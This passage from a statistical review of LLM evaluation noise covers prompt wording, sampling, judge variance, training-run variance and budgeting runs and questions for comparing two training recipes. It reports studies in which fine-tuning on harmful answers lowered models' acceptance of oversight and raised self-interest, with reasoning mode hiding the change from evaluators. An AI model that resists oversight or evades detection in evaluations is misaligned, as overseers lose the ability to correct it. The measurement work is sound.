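The sampling noise estimates for the commercial models are too low. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings because its provider's service doesn't let users set a random seed, so its measured sampling noise was zero on all ten questions. Claude's median ratio of 0.46 therefore reflects only sensitivity to wording, even though it looks reliable. They also call the figures for the two GPT models lower bounds.

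The larger source varied among the open models. Sampling noise exceeded the wording effect on all ten questions for Yi-6B and on nine for Phi3-Mini. For Mistral-7B, wording had the larger effect on five questions and sampling on two, and the pattern for Qwen2.5-7B was similar. But the two effects are not quite comparable, because Nguyen and Ahmad measured sampling noise at temperature 1 and tested the wordings at temperature 0, with one reply per wording.

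Averaging over wordings only works when they are interchangeable, and the three tones probably aren't. Both non-neutral tones pushed the models, on average, toward secular and self-expressive answers, whereas random wordings would not share a direction. Averaged over the ten descriptions of the respondent, Mistral-7B moved by 2.4 map units when the tone changed, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about 3 units apart under the neutral tone, so a researcher who tested one model with a neutral prompt and another with a combative one could produce a gap nearly as large as the one between those two models.

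Smaller changes sometimes mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Some of those answers may have changed because of the persona rather than prompt sensitivity, since a "world citizen" and "an average human being" could hold different views.

The distance between the prompts also explains most of the large prompt share that Haase and colleagues found for originality. Four of their ten prompts only rephrased, reordered or reformatted the basic prompt or added typos, and these scored about the same as the original. The prompts that raised originality set a different task, for example by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Models responded unequally to that prompt, with Grok 4.1 ranking first under it and as low as 11th under others. With the same models, a developer would therefore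 get a much larger wording component by treating such prompts as rewordings than by using only near-synonyms.

### A setting that hid the change

In Kaplan's data, whether Qwen reasoned before answering mattered more than any source of noise. The weights were the same in both columns of this table, which gives the change in self-interest scores relative to the correct-only fine-tune:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
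|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have found nothing until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Reasoning similarly masked the change on questions about accepting oversight, which are the closest to the developer's questions. With reasoning off, acceptance fell by 10 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful and by 17 points when all of them were.

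In a separate experiment on the 75% model, Kaplan found that reasoning capped at 256 tokens was enough to shrink the drop in self-interest scores from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also shrank the drop, from 23 points to 15, but Kaplan considers the effect of filler uncertain.

One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning changed direct answers most. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the model's earlier safety training. Reasoning also pushes every model toward the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't explain a 30-point gap. The model also didn't seem to be reaching bad conclusions in its reasoning and then hiding them, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies.

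Kaplan reports each finding of "no change" as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With reasoning on, the bound on the difference in self-interest score between the 75% model and the correct-only model was 2.9 points, and 4.3 in a second training run. Both are within Kaplan's 5-point reference. A bound is more informative than a non-significant result, which may only mean that the test was too small. With reasoning off, the 4.7-point drop at 25% harmful was not significant, but its bound was 9.2 points, so the test could have missed a substantial change.

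Kaplan computed the bounds after the experiments, and those for Qwen with reasoning on don't account for differences of up to 3 points between servers. The bounds also apply to only one setting. The 75% model passed with a bound of 2.9 points, but the same weights scored 30 points lower when Kaplan switched reasoning off.

### The scorer as a fourth source

Kaplan attributed at most 16% of one reply's variance to the scorer, while Messing found that judges were the largest source of variance. Messing had three AI judges label 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Each item was a hazardous request and a model's reply to it. Each judge labeled every item safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for 50,760 labels in total.

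Messing kept the replies fixed and used "prompt wording" to mean the wording of the judge's instructions, so the result that wording hardly matters doesn't apply to the questions put to the tested model. The data also don't include that model's sampling noise. The five wordings were close paraphrases written by a language model, and Messing regards the estimate as a lower bound.

The interaction between item and judge was the largest component of a single label's variance, at 43.9%, while wording contributed about 4%. The judges agreed on most items and disagreed on a small group of borderline replies.

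These shares would also change for an average score. The interaction takes a new value for each of the 141 items, so it mostly averages out, but a judge's overall strictness doesn't, because it is the same for every item. In an average based on one judge, a strictness component of about 0.3% of a single label's variance would therefore contribute as much as the interaction. Similarly, the run component in the developer's example accounts for under 1% of one reply's variance but 81% of the gap's variance.

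Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 3%. More capable judges may not solve the problem. In a smaller follow-up, the item-by-judge interaction made up 61% of the variance with three leading commercial models as judges, compared with 24% with the original mix of judges.

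Two differences in design account for much of the disagreement between Messing and Kaplan. Kaplan measured the scorer's noise by giving one scorer the same 600 replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels matched. The scorer is therefore consistent, but another scorer might be consistently different. Messing's shares also describe the safety labels themselves, which change when a judge is stricter, whereas Kaplan's describe the gap between two models, which doesn't change when a judge is 5 points stricter with both.

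What remains in a gap is the interaction between scorer and recipe, meaning that some scorers favor one model. If the developer has $S$ scorers grade all the replies, this adds another term to the variance of the gap:

$$\frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{rec}\times\text{scorer}}}{S}$$

Suppose three AI judges, all told to count only plain acceptance, put the developer's gap at 2, 4 and 6 points, a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap already had a standard error of 2.1 points from the questions, wordings and replies. Using one judge would raise that to 2.9, while averaging all three would bring it down to 2.4. Scoring more replies with the same judge would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge.

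The scoring rule mattered in this way in one case in Kaplan's data. Excluding replies that misread the question, and so took no position on the model's own conduct, removed 24 to 30% of Llama's paired replies. The large drops remained about the same size. But a 5-point improvement in Qwen after fine-tuning on correct advice, tested with reasoning off, shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. The developer is studying a gap of about that size.

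The scoring format also matters. In another experiment, Messing had the judges rate how conservative models' answers to political prompts were. When the judges used a scale from 1 to 5, differences between the answers accounted for 72% of the variance of a single score, and the judge-related parts for about 15%. When they instead chose the more conservative of two answers, differences between items accounted for 13%, and the judge-related parts for about 50%. Messing cautions that the two experiments also posed the question differently, so the scoring format may not explain the whole change.

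### The source that few of them repeated

Of the four, only Kaplan trained any recipe twice. The two Qwen recipes described earlier and one Llama recipe give three pairs of self-interest scores, relative to the correct-only fine-tune:

| Recipe | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75% harmful, reasoning on | −1.2 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen, 100% harmful, reasoning on | −12.1 | −12.4 | 0.3 |
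| Llama, 100% harmful | −30.6 | −25.3 | 5.3 |

Kaplan concludes that the runs agreed within their intervals, but Llama's two runs are 5.3 points apart. Sampling noise could give the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 3.7 points, so either sampling noise or training variance might explain much of the gap.

If all three recipes have the same variance between runs, averaging half the squared difference between the two runs of each recipe gives a rough estimate of it. The result is 4.9 squared points, or a standard deviation of 2.2 points, including sampling noise. With only three pairs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 1.3 to 8.3 points. Fraser and colleagues' most variable fine-tune and the Greek test scores had larger standard deviations, and some fine-tunes in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication showed emergent misalignment with only one of two seeds.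 Using the lower end of the interval would therefore be optimistic.

Kaplan found clearer evidence of training variance in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Kaplan used published software to measure how far fine-tuning had moved Qwen's activations in the direction associated with a given trait. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, two runs of the 100% harmful recipe differed by 21% of the full shift that the recipe produced. Resampling the test prompts changed such measurements by only 1 to 3%, so an error bar based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow. However, behavior may not vary as much as these internal measurements.

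Studies without repeated training runs count training variance as part of the difference between models. Haase and colleagues attribute 41% of the variance in originality to the model, but that share includes the effects of the training recipe, the provider's default settings and chance in the single training run behind each product. Likewise, the spread between models that Nguyen and Ahmad treat as signal would include some run-to-run variation even if every recipe led to the same values on average.

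If the developer trains each recipe once, a training standard deviation of 2.2 points would add 3.1 points to the standard error of the gap. Questions, wordings and replies together add 2.1 points, so training runs would be the largest source of error in a claim about the two recipes. At the lower end of the interval for the training standard deviation, training runs would add only 1.8 points, and the choice of questions could matter as much.

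## How many questions, wordings, replies and runs a comparison needs

The developer can add more questions, wordings, replies or runs. Each addition shrinks some terms in the variance of the gap and leaves others unchanged, and the money and time required differ enormously. Messing paid about $12 for 50,760 safety labels. A good question about accepting correction may take a person half an hour to write, and a training run can cost more than the rest of the study.

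### Dividing a budget between two levels

Wordings and replies are the simplest case. Call each wording a group and the replies to it units, where one unit is a reply from each of the two models. If the developer buys $N$ wordings and collects $K$ units for each, the variance and the cost are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{group}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unit}}}{K}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,(c_{\text{group}} + K\,c_{\text{unit}})$$

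Here $c_{\text{group}}$ is the price of writing and checking a wording, and $c_{\text{unit}}$ is the price of collecting and scoring a pair of replies. Multiplying the two expressions removes $N$, so the $K$ that minimizes the product is the best choice at any budget. Only two parts of the product depend on $K$. One, $K\sigma^2_{\text{group}}c_{\text{unit}}$, grows with $K$, and the other, $\sigma^2_{\text{unit}}c_{\text{group}}/K$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

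$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{group}}}{c_{\text{unit}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unit}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}}$$

In the running example, the reply component is 0.086 and the recipe-by-wording component is 0.004, a ratio of 21.5. If a new wording costs as much as one pair of replies, $K$ is 4.6, so the developer should collect about five replies per wording. The 10 replies in the original design would be right if a wording cost nearly five times as much as a pair of replies.

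The same rule gives the number of wordings per question, with questions as the groups and wordings as the units. The variance components are 0.006 for questions and 0.004 for wordings. If a question costs six times as much as a wording, the best number of wordings per question is $\sqrt{6 \times 0.004/0.006}$, or 2. Five wordings would be best only if a question cost about 37 times as much as a wording.

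At these prices, the developer's 40 questions with 5 wordings each and 10 replies per wording cost as much as 135 questions with 2 wordings each and 5 replies per wording. Leaving training runs aside, the new design lowers the standard error of the gap from 2.1 to 1.6 points with a third fewer replies. The developer doesn't need to hit the best values exactly, since the same precision would cost 15% more with 10 replies per wording instead of 5, and 18% more with 2.

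When answering a question takes several stages, the best number of repeats at each stage also depends on how many tokens each stage uses. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) studies systems that gather documents before they answer. The same token budget covered 446 questions with two attempts at gathering evidence and one reading of each result, 174 questions with two attempts and five readings of each, or 298 questions with three attempts and one reading of each. If tokens are the only constraint, these figures imply that an attempt uses about 1.6 times as many tokens as a reading. By the rule above, five readings per attempt would be the best choice only if the variance between readings were about 16 times the variance between attempts.

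The number of replies can also vary from question to question. For a fixed set of questions, *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) recommends giving each question a number of replies proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, known as Neyman allocation. Suppose the old model accepts correction 60% of the time on 10 of the questions and 99% of the time on the other 30. With 2,000 replies in total, each of the 10 questions should get about 124 replies and each of the other 30 about 25. This lowers the variance due to replies by 42% compared with 50 replies for every question. Replies contribute only a fifth of the developer's variance when training runs are excluded, so that total would fall by about 8%.

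The standard deviations aren't known in advance, so Jo and Wilson propose estimating them from a first round with the same number of replies to each question. That round has to be reasonably large. With only five replies per question, a model that accepts correction 90% of the time on some question has a 59% chance of accepting it in all five. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the question gets no more replies. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which allocation based on a small first round was less efficient than an equal split.

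### When repeating a question is wasteful

Messing and Wang seem to disagree about repeated replies. Messing compared three ways to allocate the same number of calls, using a pool of 200 exam questions from MMLU. The first method used one wording and three replies per question. The second used one wording and one reply, so it covered three times as many questions. The third used the estimated variance components to choose the numbers of questions, wordings and replies. In 1,000 simulated evaluations at each total number of calls, the first method used two-thirds of its calls on repeats that added almost nothing. Wang, however, found that averaging replies in a paired comparison let an evaluator detect much smaller gaps.

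The conflict disappears once it is clear what else the calls could have bought. A repeated reply reduces only the reply noise. A first reply to a new question reduces the reply noise by just as much and also reduces the error from the choice of questions. Suppose that, in a paired comparison, replies have four times the variance of questions, which is close to what Wang found on MATH500. Taking the question variance as 1, the variance of the gap is:

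| Design | Replies per model | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 reply each | 200 | 0.025 |
| 200 questions, 3 replies each | 600 | 0.012 |
| 600 questions, 1 reply each | 600 | 0.008 |

With only 200 questions, collecting three replies to each instead of one more than halves the variance. If 600 questions are available with no extra effort, asking each one once reduces the variance further. Large reply noise is therefore a reason to collect more replies, but not necessarily to the same questions. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general result for a similar estimate. When the total number of replies is fixed and new independent prompts take no extra effort to get, one reply per prompt gives the smallest variance. In the allocation rule, this is the case where adding a group takes no extra effort.

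Messing's pool was also limited, to 200 questions, and both single-wording strategies stopped improving once they had used them all. The strategy based on variance components moved on to other wordings and ended with about half the error of the usual one-wording evaluation. Rewording an old question helps more than repeating it, because it averages out the effect of the wording as well as the reply noise, but it helps less than adding a new question.

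If the claim concerns only a fixed set of questions, the choice of questions adds no error once the evaluator uses them all. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the question term by $1 - M/N_0$ when an evaluator samples $M$ of the $N_0$ questions in a benchmark, so the term reaches zero when $M = N_0$. Any remaining error comes from wordings, replies and other sources, so further effort should go to reducing those.

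The developer writes the questions and can write more, so new questions are more useful than repeats beyond the few that the rule allows. A researcher who places models on the cultural map from the Integrated Values Survey cannot add questions, because ten questions define that map and an eleventh would change what it measures.

### Planning from a pilot

The allocation rule needs variance components before the main study begins, and a small pilot can supply rough estimates. When Messing had AI judges assess how conservative some replies were, a pilot with 30 items and three wordings of the judges' instructions identified the same largest sources of variance as the full study, which used 150 items and five wordings. The pilot cost $16 and the full study cost $75. When the judges compared two replies, the pilot's forecast of the full study's variance was within 5.8% of the actual value. When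 they rated replies from 1 to 5, the forecast was 25.5% too low, which makes the standard error 14% too small. The pilot's items were a subset of the full study's, so a pilot with separate items might be less accurate.

A score is less precise when its questions share a source. Anthropic points out that several questions about one passage of text carry less information than the same number about different passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of school mathematics problems, each generated from a template. The average score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, was still about 13.5 points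 wide and contained the true score in only 51% of the draws.

The developer could easily make this mistake by asking a language model to write 200 questions from 20 situations. Variants of one template had a correlation of about 0.74 in Qiu's data. If the gap between the two models were as strongly correlated across the developer's variants, the design effect would be $1 + 9 \times 0.74$, or 7.7, and the 200 questions would be worth about 26 independent ones. The correlation for the gap may well be lower, since part of what variants share is how hard they are for both models. Still, "200 questions" in this section means 200 different situations.

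Qiu's main result is that earlier data can forecast such losses. Estimates from 15 of the original problems predicted that concentrating the test on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor on other problems was 3.52. The simple design-effect formula gave 2.77 because it ignores that Qiu drew the templates from a small pool without replacement. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two software projects.

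Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, asked three models about 20 Central and Eastern European brands in eight languages and scored the sentiment of 12,933 replies. Where the study repeated prompts, sampling noise accounted for 35% of the variance in a single reply's sentiment score and the query language for 32%. Żatuchin then calculated how to improve a design that collects five replies to each of five paraphrases per brand, all in one language. Five more replies to each paraphrase would take 25 more queries per brand and lower the error variance for comparing brands by 5%. Three more languages would take 75 more queries per brand and lower it by 75%.

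Żatuchin concludes that evaluators should spread their queries over languages and models before collecting a sixth reply to any prompt. But the variance components have no confidence intervals yet, so the true saving could differ from 75%. The scores are also weak evidence, since 92% of the replies were exactly neutral. Averaging over languages is a further problem because companies choose which languages they use, and a brand that sells only in Poland gains nothing from a more precise average that includes Estonian.

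### How many runs per recipe

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% level. The estimated gap then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors in 80% of repetitions. Estimates fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time, so the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

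If the averages of separate runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between two recipes with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Setting the true gap $\Delta$ equal to $z_1 + z_2$ standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $z_1$ is 1.96 and $z_2$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

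Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their Greek fine-tunes, with $\sigma$ = 4.4 points and 90% power. Detecting their largest observed difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference about 40. They did not have the resources for either. With 80% power, the numbers would be 8 and 30. All four figures depend on an estimate of $\sigma$ from only three runs, which has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the ends of that interval, detecting the 6.3-point difference with 90% power would take 3 runs or about 400 per recipe.

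One accuracy difference survived in their study because they compared 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair. Models trained with and without a second phase of examples that contain no reasoning differed by 6.9 points on average (*p* = 0.0008). Developers who try many variants can use the same approach. If every variant either includes or omits an ingredient, all the variants together serve as replications for testing that ingredient, as long as its effect is similar across them.

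### The developer's four points

With a training standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives the developer 9 runs per recipe for a 4-point gap. But it counts only the variation between runs, so the answer would hold only with an unlimited supply of questions. The full variance formula from the mixed model gives, for $I$ questions, $J$ wordings and $K$ replies per run,

$$R = \frac{2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{IJK}\right)}{\left(\dfrac{\Delta}{z_1+z_2}\right)^2 - 2\left(\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rec}\times q}}{I} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rec}\times w}}{IJ}\right)}$$

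The denominator is the maximum allowable variance minus the variance from questions and wordings. To detect a 4-point difference with 80% power, the maximum is $(0.04/2.8)^2$, or 0.000204. With 40 questions, the recipe-by-question term alone is $2 \times 0.006/40$, or 0.0003. This makes the denominator negative, so no number of runs is enough. Even with unlimited runs, wordings and replies, the developer would need at least 59 questions.

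Part of the 0.006 component may be an interaction between questions and individual runs, which averages out over runs. If that interaction made up half of the component, the 40 questions could be enough, but only with well over 100 runs per recipe. If the developer claims only that the recipes differ on these 40 questions, the recipe-by-question term drops out and 12 runs per recipe are enough.

With 200 questions, 2 wordings and 1 reply per run, questions and wordings use up 0.00008, which leaves 0.000124. The numerator is $2 \times (0.0009 + 0.086/400)$, or 0.00223, so the developer needs 18 runs per recipe. One reply per prompt is enough here because every run adds another. Other designs compare as follows:

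| Questions × wordings × replies per run | Runs per recipe if training SD is 3 points | Runs per recipe if training SD is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 5 × 10 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 100 × 2 × 1 | 61 | 30 |
| 200 × 2 × 1 | 18 | 8 |
| 200 × 5 × 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 400 × 1 × 1 | 15 | 6 |
| 1,000 × 1 × 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Unlimited questions | 9 | 3 |

These figures assume the standard error is known. Estimating it from the runs requires about one more run per recipe, which matters most in the last column.

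Going from 100 questions to 200 saves 43 runs per recipe, while going from 400 to 1,000 saves only 4. With 200 questions, using five wordings and ten replies per wording instead of two wordings and one reply also saves 4 runs, but it raises the total replies per recipe from 7,200 to 140,000. That is worthwhile only if a run costs more than generating and scoring about 33,000 replies. Using 400 questions with one wording each, instead of 200 with two, saves 3 runs and needs no extra replies.

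All the designs assume that the developer can rerun both recipes. If the old model is a single checkpoint that nobody can retrain, rerunning the new recipe doesn't remove the random variation from the old model's training run. The standard error then can't fall below 3 points, and the smallest gap the study can detect with 80% power is 8.4 points.

### Claiming that nothing changed

Developers often hope to find no difference. For example, a company that retrains a model to improve its coding may want to show that the model still accepts correction as readily as before. A non-significant result on a test for a difference doesn't show that the behavior hasn't changed.

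A non-significant result can't support a claim of no change, because a weak test usually gives that result even when the recipes differ. With one run per recipe and the original 40 questions, the gap has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the recipes really differed by 4 points, the test would miss the difference about 86% of the time. Reporting such results as "no change" would also reward the developer for running a smaller study.

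Equivalence testing assumes that the two models differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The developer then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the new model is worse by the margin or more, and the other against the hypothesis that it is better by the margin or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the developer concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. Kaplan's equivalence bounds use the same interval but report the smallest margin that would pass.

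Suppose the developer sets an equivalence margin of 5 points and compares the two existing checkpoints. The gap is 4 points with a standard error of 2.1, so its 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. The gap narrowly misses significance in the usual 5% test for a difference, and it fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past 5 points. The study was therefore too small to establish either a difference or equivalence.

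Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true gap is zero, 80% power requires a standard error of about the margin divided by 2.9. With a 4-point margin, 200 questions, 2 wordings and 1 reply per run, the developer would need 21 runs per recipe, compared with the 18 needed to detect a 4-point difference. With a 2-point margin, 200 questions could never be enough. The developer would need roughly 1,000 questions, 2 wordings and 62 runs per recipe.

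The developer has to choose the margin based on how the model will be used, before seeing the interval, because afterwards they can always find a margin that passes. Two models with equivalent averages can also behave very differently on particular questions. If the new model always refused correction on one of the 40 questions and the old one always accepted it, the average would fall by only 2.5 points, well inside a 5-point margin. If that question described an operator stopping a dangerous action, it would matter more than the average. The developer should therefore set separate, stricter limits for the questions where a failure would do the most harm.

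### When only one run is affordable

Eighteen runs per recipe is realistic for a light fine-tune but infeasible for a large model trained from scratch. A developer with one full run of each recipe still has some options.

A developer can repeat only the post-training stage, which is enough if both recipes share a base model. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that the choice of pretraining run matters little. If it mattered as much as in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiments, repeating post-training would capture only about 37% of the variance between full runs, and a true standard deviation of 3 points would be measured as 1.8.

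The developer can also estimate the training variance from smaller models, by training a small version of each recipe many times. Suppose ten runs of a small model give a standard deviation of 2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.7. If the large model varies by the same 2 points, a gap between two single runs, tested on the original 40 questions, has to reach about 7 points to be significant. If the standard deviation is 3.7, the gap has to reach about 11. The 4-point gap is below both thresholds, while a 15-point gap would be significant in either case.

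Qiu's results show why it is attractive to borrow variance estimates from earlier systems. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks in a test came from one software project, resampling projects within the test produced intervals that never contained the true score, because the variation between projects can't be estimated from one project. Widening the intervals with the borrowed estimates brought coverage back to about 95%. Similarly, the variation between training runs can't be estimated from a single run.

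But Qiu borrowed the variance between groups of questions, for systems that had all attempted the same tasks. The correction also failed on a different measure, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. In the most concentrated design, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Borrowing training variance across model sizes is a larger extrapolation, and the evidence on how that variance changes with size is mixed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe applying their own estimate to other model families as an assumption.

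The small models should at least share the large model's training method and be tested on the same questions, and their acceptance rates should be similar. If a small model accepts correction 70% of the time and the large one 95%, the same spread in log-odds is about four times as wide in percentage points for the small model. The developer should transfer the estimate on the log-odds scale and convert it back to percentage points.

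The last option is to make a claim only about the two checkpoints, which requires no assumption about other training runs and takes much less compute. With 163 questions, 2 wordings and 5 replies, the developer could detect a 4-point gap between the checkpoints with 80% power. That takes 1,630 replies per model, fewer than the 2,000 already collected. The claim covers other questions like these, but it assumes that the questions and wordings represent the situations the models will meet. It does not apply to later checkpoints, even those trained with the same recipe, so each new checkpoint needs its own test.
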